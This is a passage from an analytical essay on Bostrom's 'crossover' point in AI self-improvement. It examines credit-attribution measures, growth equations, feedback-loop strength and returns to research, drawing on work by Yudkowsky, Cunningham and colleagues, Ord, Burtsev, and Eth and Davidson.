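Research consists of steps, and AI speeds up some of them more than others. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the relevant argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

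Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and AI does 80 of those hours' work ten times as fast. AI's part then takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 5.

Now suppose that writing code used to take 30 of the 100 hours and AI reduces this to nothing. The project then takes 70 hours, so it is only 1.43 times as fast. AI's counterfactual share is 30%, even if it writes every line of the code. To double the speed, AI would have to remove 50 of the 100 hours.

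The same rule applies to the Google example in *Superintelligence 6*, where even an instant search engine would save employees only 0.5% of their time. The post also mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thinking can't speed up progress much because slower processes will soon hold it back.

The measures disagree sharply about the project that AI cut from 100 hours to 28:

| Measure | AI's share |
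|---|---|
| Tasks, weighted by the hours they used to take | 80% |
| Counterfactual share | 72% |
| Shapley value, if AI can't do any of the project alone | 36% |
| Marginal contribution, from making the AI faster still | 29% |
| Hours that AI's part now takes | 29% |

The last row shows why hours are a poor measure of effort. As an AI gets faster, its part of the work takes less time, so its share of the hours falls even though it contributes more.

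Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen one after another and that the amount of work in each stays the same, but neither is true of real projects. If engineers used to write code while they waited for experiments to finish, faster coding may save no time. If people have to spend 10 extra hours checking the AI's code, the speed-up in the coding example falls from 1.43 to 1.25. But when code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers may work differently, such as by building better tools or testing ideas they would once have skipped. The law can therefore underestimate AI's benefit over a longer period.

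Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that one from 50 units to 5 makes training 1.8 times as efficient, but further improvements can never make it more than twice as efficient. The AI may keep finding better algorithms for that process, but they will have less and less effect on the total.

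### More than one dimension

Bostrom's strict condition, that the system must dominate in every significant dimension, avoids having to combine the dimensions into an overall total. It isn't obvious how to do that when AI leads in some dimensions and people lead in others.

Baron and colleagues use their own paper to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on jobs that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Their reply to the question of who contributed more is "contributed more what?" They argue that these different kinds of contribution can't be combined into one stable overall ranking, and conclude that we should talk directly about ideas, hours or words.

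Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend the opposite view. They cite a large body of psychological research to argue that people think of causes as contributing to different degrees, and say that degrees give scientists useful information, such as which causes to prioritise. Both sides have a point about AI. A company deciding where to invest needs to know how much AI contributes to each part of its research, but an overall percentage depends on how much weight each part gets.

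The table shows the effect of the weights, using invented figures.

| Dimension | AI's share | Weight if code matters most | Weight if ideas and chips matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Running experiments | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Choosing problems | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Designing chips | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| AI's overall share | | 62% | 41% |

Neither set of weights is wrong, so we can't tell from the overall share whether this AI has passed the crossover. It does not meet Bostrom's strict condition under either set of weights, because people still lead in two of the four dimensions.

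An advantage of the strict condition is that it needs no weights. If AI supplies more than half of the effort in every dimension, its overall share is above half whatever the weights are, and the same reasoning applies if it supplies less than half in every dimension. The disadvantage is that a single dimension where people still lead, such as chip design, could delay the crossover for years.

### Matching the measure to the question

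The crossover is well defined when the contributions of AI and people are additive. It is also clear enough when AI leads in every significant dimension and would outperform people if each worked alone. In a wide range of cases between these, AI speeds up progress a great deal but can't replace people, or it leads in some kinds of work and trails in others. Whether an AI has passed the crossover then depends on the convention for dividing credit, so two careful people can reach different answers from the same evidence.

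This doesn't make the measures useless, because each answers a narrower question well.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How much of the work have people handed over? | Share of tasks or code |
| What would a little more AI add? | Marginal contribution, or share of cost if the company spends well |
| How much slower would progress be without AI? | Counterfactual share |
| How should two parties split the credit for joint work? | Shapley value |
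| Has AI overtaken people as the source of progress? | What each would achieve alone, in every significant dimension |

The last question is the closest to Bostrom's and the hardest to answer with existing data. For now, the counterfactual share is the best substitute for a single overall figure, because it needs only an estimate of the speed-up. Anyone who uses it should say that reading it as AI's share of the credit assumes that the contributions of people and AI add together. If people and AI work better together than apart, the figure will make AI look closer to the crossover than it is.

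Asking staff for a percentage is riskier. Baron and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which people who gave middling answers about how much one thing caused another also tended to have little confidence in those answers. An engineer may attribute 50% of last month's progress to AI only because they are unsure.

A few signs suggest that someone is misusing a measure:

- The shares for people and AI add up to more than 100%, which usually means that both include the benefit of working together.
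- A company cites the share of code that AI writes as if it were a speed-up, without saying how much of the schedule coding used to take.
- A speed-up on one task appears as a speed-up of research as a whole.
- The figure doesn't say what it compares AI with, such as no AI at all or last year's tools.
- AI's share changes when someone splits a team in two or counts several agents as one.
- AI's share falls because AI has become faster or cheaper, although it is doing as much work as before.

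## Working out what the crossover does to the speed of progress

After the crossover, an AI supplies more than half of the effort behind its own improvement. Bostrom calls this phase strong recursive self-improvement, and expects it to bring explosive growth "under a fairly wide range of different shapes of the recalcitrance curve". He illustrates this prediction with two short calculations in a box in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*.

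### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the simpler scenario, recalcitrance stays constant, all the effort comes from the AI, and the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself. Its effort then equals its intelligence *I*. If *R* is the recalcitrance:

dI/dt = I/R

The solution is exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/R), where *A* is the starting level. If *R* is 10 and time is in months, the AI's capability doubles every 6.9 months. The doubling time stays constant, so the speed of growth depends entirely on *R*. Bostrom thinks doubling might take only seconds in some scenarios, but the same equation with a larger *R* describes an AI whose capability doubles once a century.

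This scenario leaves out people, who still supply nearly half of the effort just after the crossover. If they contribute a constant amount *c*, the AI's proportional growth rate is (1 + c/I)/R. With *R* at 10, the rate is 20% a month at the crossover, 11% once the AI supplies 90% of the effort, and close to 10% after that. The AI improves faster than people alone could improve it, but its percentage growth slows as it takes over the work.

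The other scenario is the dramatic one. Before the AI can contribute much, a constant outside effort *c* doubles its capability every 18 months. Steady effort can produce exponential growth only if the work keeps getting easier, so Bostrom infers that recalcitrance is falling as 1/*I*. An AI that is twice as capable is half as hard to improve by a given amount. Dividing *c* by 1/*I* gives:

dI/dt = cI

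An 18-month doubling time makes *c* about 0.0385 a month. At the crossover the AI's own effort *I* has grown to equal *c*, so the total effort has doubled. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next four doublings take 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the tenth takes about 18 hours. Bostrom puts a thousandfold gain at 17.9 months after the crossover (more precisely, 17.97), and the formula gives an infinite result at 18 months.

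Capability goes to infinity here mainly because recalcitrance falls. If the outside effort stopped at the crossover, the AI's capability would still go to infinity, but after 26 months instead of 18. With constant recalcitrance, it would never reach infinity, even if the AI did all the work of improving itself.

Bostrom bases the 18 months on Moore's law (the long-running trend of computing power per dollar doubling about that often) combined with advances in software. But the semiconductor industry kept that trend going by hiring more people and building more expensive factories. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that Moore's law alone would look slower after allowing for these growing inputs, but thinks adding software makes 18 months "more historically plausible".

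The economic evidence is less favourable to Bostrom. Cunningham and colleagues report that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate, and historical studies of software and AI algorithms also find diminishing returns. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has not fallen nearly as fast as 1/*I*. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that the case for runaway self-improvement, including Bostrom's, rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support.

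### Nothing sudden happens at half

Bostrom switches equations at the crossover, so the AI's growth rate appears to double at that instant. This happens only because the earlier equation leaves out the AI's own effort, which must already have been nearly half of the total a month before the crossover.

We can remove the jump by using dI/dt = (c + I)I from the start. The AI's share of the effort, s = I/(c + I), then follows a simple rule:

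s = 0.5e^(ct)

Here *t* is the number of months since the crossover, so it is negative before then. The share doubles every 18 months, from 12.5% to 25% to 50%, and the formula stops working when the share would reach 100%.

| Months from the crossover | AI's share of effort | Capability (1 at the crossover) | Doubling time at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | 12.5% | 0.14 | 15.8 months |
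| −18 | 25% | 0.33 | 13.5 months |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 9 months |
| 7.5 | 67% | 2 | 6 months |
| 12 | 79% | 3.8 | 3.7 months |
| 17.97 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 13 hours |

Growth is already speeding up in the first row, three years before the crossover, and doesn't change abruptly at the crossover itself. Someone tracking only the AI's capability couldn't tell which month the crossover happened.

At the crossover, the AI supplies half of the effort applied to the system, so a 1% rise in its own effort raises the total by only 0.5%. The same rise adds 0.25% when the AI supplies a quarter of the effort and 0.9% when it supplies nine-tenths. Bostrom writes that the crossover "fundamentally changes the dynamic" because any gain in capability now brings a proportional gain in the effort applied to the system, but this is fully true only when people's contribution is negligible.

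Extra outside help can lower an AI's share of the effort behind its own improvement while speeding up its progress. Suppose two AIs in this scenario are equally capable, but one is exactly at the crossover and the other has ten times as much outside help. The second AI supplies only 9% of the effort, but under the formula its capability reaches infinity in about 6 months, compared with 18 months for the first.

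### When growth speeds up

Bostrom doesn't say what would have to be true for growth to accelerate in general, but his equation yields a condition after a little algebra. It needs two exponents. Let the AI's effort be I^k, so that *k* measures how strongly its effort responds to its capability, and let recalcitrance be I^p. If *p* is positive, the AI gets harder to improve as it becomes more capable, and if *p* is negative it gets easier. With constant outside effort *c*:

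dI/dt = (c + I^k) / I^p

A 1% rise in capability raises the AI's effort by *k*%. Since the AI supplies only a share *s* of the total, total effort rises by *ks*%. Recalcitrance meanwhile rises by *p*%, so the speed of improvement changes by *ks* − *p* percent. For proportional growth to accelerate, speed has to rise by more than the 1% that capability did:

ks − p > 1

Equivalently, for positive *k*, the AI's share has to exceed (1 + p)/k.

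| *k* | *p* | Share at which growth starts to accelerate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Any share above zero | Bostrom's dramatic scenario |
| 1 | 0 | Never | Growth settles down to exponential |
| 3 | 0 | One-third | Acceleration starts before the crossover |
| 3 | 1 | Two-thirds | Growth is still slowing at the crossover |
| 1 | 1 | Never | Growth becomes linear |

A majority share is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. In the last row, the AI supplies 99% of the effort behind its own improvement, yet its proportional growth rate falls slightly more than tenfold as its capability rises tenfold. In the third row, growth speeds up while people still do most of the work.

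The crossover and the start of acceleration coincide only if *k* equals 2(1 + *p*). This is true, for example, when *k* = 1 and *p* = −0.5, in which case recalcitrance falls, but more slowly than Bostrom assumed. His argument gives no particular reason to choose this combination.

The condition is a special case of the test that Cunningham and colleagues use for self-sustaining acceleration. They add up every route by which a higher level of technology affects the speed of further improvement. If a 1% rise in the level raises that speed by more than 1% in total, growth accelerates. If the speed rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. They roughly estimate that the feedback in AI research is still too weak for acceleration.

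The relevant measure of credit is the AI's marginal contribution, which equals its share in Bostrom's equation because the equation adds contributions together. When people and AI depend on each other, the counterfactual share could be a poor guide to acceleration.

### Returns and shares in a nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had described the threshold in terms of returns rather than shares. It uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in such a pile can sustain itself only if each neutron produces, on average, at least one new neutron by splitting atoms. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006, and its neutron count then doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky asks whether an improvement in intelligence, once reinvested,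 similarly leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

The pile also shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose it has a steady outside source of neutrons and each neutron produces an average of 0.5 more. Half of all the neutrons then come from the pile's own reactions, so by Bostrom's test it is at the crossover. If the average is 0.9, the pile produces 90% of its own neutrons. In both cases the neutron count settles at a fixed level, and it dies away without the source. For the reaction to grow by itself, each neutron must produce more than one other on average. Yudkowsky warns that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy, but the same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop with outside input.

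In an earlier post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed telling a strong loop from a weak one by giving the process a sudden gift and seeing how much its output speeds up. He doubted that computers from ten years in the future would help Intel's engineers much, and suggested they might shorten an 18-month doubling time to 17 months. One commenter objected that engineers need modern computers to simulate modern chips, and Yudkowsky replied that clusters of older machines would probably do.

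He then imagined that everyone, including the engineers, was software running on the chips the engineers designed. Chips six doublings faster would make the whole civilisation work 64 times as fast. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, and the one after that 4.5, so the total can never exceed 36 months. Bostrom cites the post as an example similar to his own.

Bostrom's book uses "strong" to refer to the AI's majority share, while Yudkowsky's post uses it to refer to how much the pace responds to a gain. Hanson pointed out in the comments that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that his kind of recursion doesn't guarantee a sharp upward turn, and added that with poor enough returns it could be slower than the original process.

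### What the exponents depend on

The argument about explosive growth is mostly about *k* and *p*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the economists' version, which describes each exponent in terms of a familiar difficulty of research.

Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the result. Economists represent this with an exponent λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which economists represent with β. If AI becomes more efficient while compute stays fixed, a company can run proportionally more copies of it as extra researchers. Then *k* equals λ and *p* equals β − 1, so the share that the AI needs for growth to accelerate is β/λ.

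For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, growth accelerates once AI does more than 75% of the research labour. With the same λ, the threshold falls to 25% if β is 0.2, but if β is 0.9, growth doesn't accelerate even when AI does all the research. Bostrom's dramatic scenario corresponds to a β of zero, where ideas never get harder to find.

These figures include only gains in efficiency. An AI can also become cleverer, which might raise *k* well above 1, since a better researcher may find things that any number of weaker ones would miss. Ord points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and could be treated as a lower bound on what might happen. Nobody has a good model of the returns to being cleverer, the part of the process that Bostrom and Yudkowsky care about most.

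Bostrom argues that *p* might be low or falling near human level because an AI could suddenly exploit unused resources, such as the text of the internet or thousands of times as much hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why developers wouldn't have taken such easy gains earlier. An AI that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. This has been true of language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text long before the models are good at research. That is a strong point against Bostrom's argument about the internet, but not against the chance of finding a much better algorithm.

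The choice of scale also matters, because *I* has no natural unit. Replacing *I* with its square would change both exponents but leave the required share the same, while replacing it with its logarithm would change the answer. Capability that grows exponentially on the original scale rises in a straight line on the logarithmic one, so anyone claiming that progress is accelerating has to state the scale.

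### Models with separate tasks

Bostrom's equation adds people's effort to the AI's, which assumes that enough of one can always replace the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. It models AI research as many tasks that all contribute to the result, only some of which AI can do. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much work it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks.

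Self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do themselves limit research output. Using Tadepalli's value for how well work on one task can replace work on another, an AI that can do half of the tasks could never raise research output more than about sixfold, however efficient it became. At 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises, but the laboratory has to spread the same compute across more and more tasks, so it never gets near it.

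In this model, AI research can explode without ever becoming fully automated, because the outcome depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks shrink. The conditions for an explosion depend on rates of improvement, and the moment when AI does half of the tasks or half of the work has no special role in them.

Acceleration can also be temporary, since the exponents may change as an AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of a system until it can't improve that part further. They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms without a similar effect on its other abilities or on the economy. An AI could then pass the crossover, and even accelerate, with little effect outside the laboratory.

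### What the infinity at 18 months means

No physical system can become infinitely capable, and Bostrom adds that his assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the AI approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. (He calls recalcitrance "constant" here, evidently by mistake, since it falls throughout this scenario.) Ord suggests treating such an infinity as physicists do, as a sign that the model must stop applying before that date. The model can still describe the growth well up to then.

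Ord also shows that accelerating growth doesn't have to make capability infinite in a finite time. That happens only if the times needed for each further gain in capability add up to a finite total. In Bostrom's scenario, the total is 18 months. But if the speed of improvement is proportional to *I* times its own logarithm, the total is infinite, so capability is finite at every date even though it grows faster than any exponential. The condition *ks* − *p* > 1 therefore means that growth is accelerating at the moment. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, more is required, such as exponents that keep *ks* − *p* clearly above 1 for good.

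His most practical point is about the generation time, which is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. In Bostrom's scenario the tenth doubling takes 18 hours, which couldn't happen if each improvement had to wait for a new model that took a month to train. If each monthly model were ten times as capable as the last, capability would grow 100,000-fold in five months, which is extraordinary but finite. But even small fixed improvements would reach infinity in a finite time if each took half as long as the one before. A curve like Bostrom's therefore requires the generation time to approach zero.

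An AI that has just passed the crossover may be doing most of the research, but if its successors still take months to train, its progress will come in steps of that length. Progress could then become much faster only if each step became much larger, the AI found faster ways to train, or it could improve itself without a full training run.

### The argument for a fast takeoff

Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely also depends on what happens before the crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace lays out his argument in ten steps, some of which he leaves unstated:

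1. Growth in intelligence is optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. People will then put more effort into AI research.
4. Effort will stay high relative to recalcitrance for a while before the crossover.
5. Either this high ratio will itself produce explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. A human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
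7. After that, effort will climb ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance won't rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. The AI will therefore get from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. The whole journey from human level will probably take minutes to years.

Grace doesn't think the argument holds, and considers step 5 the most controversial. She notes that the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about its two halves. Bostrom gives reasons to expect more effort, but more effort may not be enough to produce explosive growth. Without an estimate of where the crossover lies, there is also no reason to think it is close, which is why the complaint in her reading group that its location is missing is so damaging. An AI could stay at or slightly above human level for decades while people improved it at an ordinary pace,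 and everything Bostrom says about what happens after the crossover could still be true.

She also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up progress, starting with renewable energy. Government funding rose steeply around 1980 and later fell back, but the indicators of progress she found showed surprisingly little relationship to funding, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one example, and energy hardware may respond more slowly than software, but it suggests that a surge of investment might not speed up progress much.

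If extra investment is effective, it could accelerate growth without the crossover. Suppose recalcitrance is constant, the AI's own effort rises in proportion to the AI's capability, and outside effort rises with the square of that capability because progress attracts investors. Growth then accelerates, but the AI's share of the effort keeps falling, which moves it further from the crossover. The acceleration isn't self-sustaining, because it would stop if investors stopped investing.

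Steps 7 and 8 are also weaker than they look. With *k* = 1 and constant recalcitrance, they imply exponential growth, but the argument doesn't include a doubling time, so that growth could take minutes or centuries.

Bostrom claims only that the strong feedback around the crossover tends to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been, which is a weaker claim than the one in many summaries of the chapter. He says a slow takeoff can't be excluded and that his two scenarios are only illustrations.

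This is much easier to defend. In his equation, any effort the AI adds speeds up progress, as long as people don't cut back in response. At the crossover, progress is exactly twice as fast as it would be with outside effort alone, and the speed-up keeps growing as the AI's share rises.

The feedback can save a great deal of time even when growth never accelerates. In the least favourable row of the table, recalcitrance rises in step with capability. If people working alone would need 50 years in that case to make an AI a hundred times as capable as it was at the crossover, adding the AI's own effort would cut the time to a little under a year, even though the AI's percentage growth in capability would slow throughout.

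## Measuring the strength of the feedback loop

Progress can slow even when an AI does most of the work of improving itself, and it can accelerate when the AI does much less than half. Recent research therefore focuses on the feedback itself rather than on who supplies the effort. It tests whether a modest gain in an AI's capability leads to a larger one next time if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The condition *ks* − *p* > 1 is this test applied to Bostrom's equation. Newer versions of the test split the feedback into steps that researchers might be able to measure separately.

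### From better algorithms to better AI and back

Cunningham and colleagues describe a "core feedback loop" in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms give a company a more capable AI from the same training compute, and that AI then helps find further improvements, which raise efficiency again. A shorter loop also exists because the algorithms a company already has affect how hard it is to find new ones, whether people or AI are doing the research.

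An elasticity describes the strength of each step. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.2%. Elasticities within a loop multiply, because each step works on the result of the step before, so the 1% efficiency gain speeds up improvement by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4% through the core loop. The totals for different loops are then added together, because the loops affect the same speed at the same time. If the shorter loop adds 0.5%, the total is 0.9%.

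Growth accelerates if the total is more than 1:

direct effect of existing algorithms + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

As before, a total of exactly 1 would keep percentage growth steady, so at 0.9 the growth rate slowly falls toward zero. If each 1% increase in capability added 0.3% to the speed instead of 0.2%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

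Other feedback loops add to the total. Better methods for running models let a company get more AI work out of the same chips, which can push the total past 1 even if the core loop falls short. Capable AI also earns money that buys more chips and data. A test that holds compute fixed excludes this loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower.

### A first calibration

To bring in data, they rearrange the condition into three factors:

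return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio already accounts for the shorter loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Across models, a doubling of training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is assumed to raise the score by the same amount.

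With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The last doubling made the AI 4.5 points more capable. Growth therefore accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which requires an increase of more than about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for growth to accelerate, switching to it would have to raise the productivity of the company's research as a whole by more than about 15%.

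The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI sped up engineers, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in a survey. That is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. On these figures, the three factors multiply to 0.56, below the 1 needed.

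Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also speeds up by less than its engineers do, because it needs compute as well as labour. Both points suggest the true figure was below 9%.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI improved a great deal, and the authors think the effect of each point is rising. The average would still be 9% if the first eight points had contributed nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain. The recent figure would then be 17% per point, above the threshold.

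The result is even more sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the result for several estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with the rest of the calibration unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point | Strength of the feedback, if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 42% | 0.21 |
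| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, frontier scale) | 18% | 0.47 |
| Threefold (used in the calibration) | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 13% | 0.64 |
| Tenfold (all stages) | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold estimate, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, would reverse the conclusion. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

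Another method gives a more pessimistic answer. If a company spends its money well, the percentage that one point of capability adds to research effort equals the share of the research budget spent on running AIs, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI copies that the point is worth. Older data suggest that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AIs to reach the threshold, and at 15% the whole budget wouldn't be quite enough. Cunningham and colleagues believe that companies still spend little on running AIs compared with staff and experiments. If the share were 10%, each point would add at most 3% to research effort.

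*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part, and don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration. That reading is fair, because one plausible change to one input could move the result past 1. The calibration is therefore more useful for showing which numbers matter than for determining which side of the threshold AI research is on.

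### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev similarly asks, in the language of epidemics and chain reactions, whether a slight improvement in an AI's research ability leads to another at least as large.

Reproduction number = transmitted fraction × gain / hardening

The gain is how much an improvement would raise later research productivity if none of its effect were lost. The transmitted fraction is the share of the gain that reaches the next model after review, testing, training and deployment. Hardening is the rate at which research becomes less productive as the easier discoveries run out. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the feedback loop's strength is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

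Suppose the gain is 3 and hardening is 2. If half of the gain reaches the next model, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the company improves its testing so that 80% does, the reproduction number rises to 1.2, even though the AI is no cleverer than before.

This is close to the test that Cunningham and colleagues use. In the earlier example, the shorter loop contributed 0.5, and the hardening is the 0.5 by which it fell short of steady growth. The core loop contributed 0.4, so the reproduction number is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With the stronger core loop, it is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The two tests agree in both cases.

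Burtsev's main addition is delay, the time it takes for an improvement to produce a better research AI. Delay limits how fast improvements can build on one another, but it doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. However much a company spends, an improvement's effect can't multiply by more than that number in each delay period. With a delay of six months and a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect takes at least 23 months to double.

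Fermi's nuclear pile, which Yudkowsky used to introduce the question of returns, shows how much delay can matter. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile came out late, when short-lived products of the split atoms broke down. Each neutron led to an average of only 0.9946 prompt neutrons, those released immediately, which wasn't enough to sustain the reaction. The late neutrons raised the average to just above 1, but their delay meant the reaction took two minutes to double. If prompt neutrons alone had reached the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

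An AI that can improve only through a new model, after months of training, resembles a nuclear pile whose chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. An AI that could rewrite its own software and benefit within hours would be closer to a pile whose reaction grows on prompt neutrons alone. Yudkowsky reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for cases like the second, with prompt returns well above 1.

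### Why a steep curve proves little

Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of the pile in steps. At each early step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because the reproduction number was still below 1. Anyone watching only the graph might have mistaken one of these rises for the start of a chain reaction. Fermi could predict which step would start one because he understood the physics and had calculated the reproduction number. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make that kind of calculation for AI.

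Rapid AI progress is similarly weak evidence of amplification. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress but also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same. Conversely, when the reproduction number is just above 1, amplification starts so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure the gain and the hardening over several generations of models.

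Amplification can also end if an approach to AI has a limit. Research gets harder as a system nears that limit, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture could move the limit and start another burst of amplification. The table gives Burtsev's scenarios, with the peak reproduction number calculated from the model's formula. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks.

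| Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24 years to match surveys of experts. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes. The results therefore aren't forecasts. In the second row, feedback far too weak to amplify anything still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

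### Several companies together

Companies learn from each other's papers, software and former employees, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7. Without this exchange, an improvement at either company leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large in the next cycle, then one 0.49 times as large, and the effect fades.

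Now suppose that each improvement at one company also produces 0.5 of an improvement at the other. An improvement of size 1 at the first company then produces 0.7 at that company and 0.5 at the second, for a total of 1.2. In the next cycle the first company has 0.74 and the second has 0.70, for a total of 1.44. The total grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle, so the two companies together have a reproduction number of 1.2, although neither would reach 1 alone.

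The joint number rises only if the exchange goes both ways. If the second company copies the first but gives nothing back, the number stays at 0.7. If it gives back only 0.1, the number is 0.92. With equal exchange, anything above 0.3 each way pushes the number above 1.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open group of competitors puts in 20% less research effort than a group of closed laboratories, but gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. The figures are again invented, but the mechanism is a good reason not to rely on measurements from a single company. Each laboratory could correctly report that its own feedback loop is too weak to amplify improvements while the industry as a whole is past the threshold.

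### Returns to software research

Other researchers have studied the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

One toy model starts with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up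 only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

Their measure, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. They collected estimates from several fields:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in games | 1.6 |
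| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image recognition figure is the most relevant of these to frontier AI, but its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that such data miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while researchers had increasing compute for experiments.

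*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), gives a central estimate of about 1.9 for language models. Using 1.9 instead of 1 in the earlier calibration would raise the strength of the feedback from 0.56 to 1.06. But Ho and Whitfill put little trust in such figures and argue that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models.

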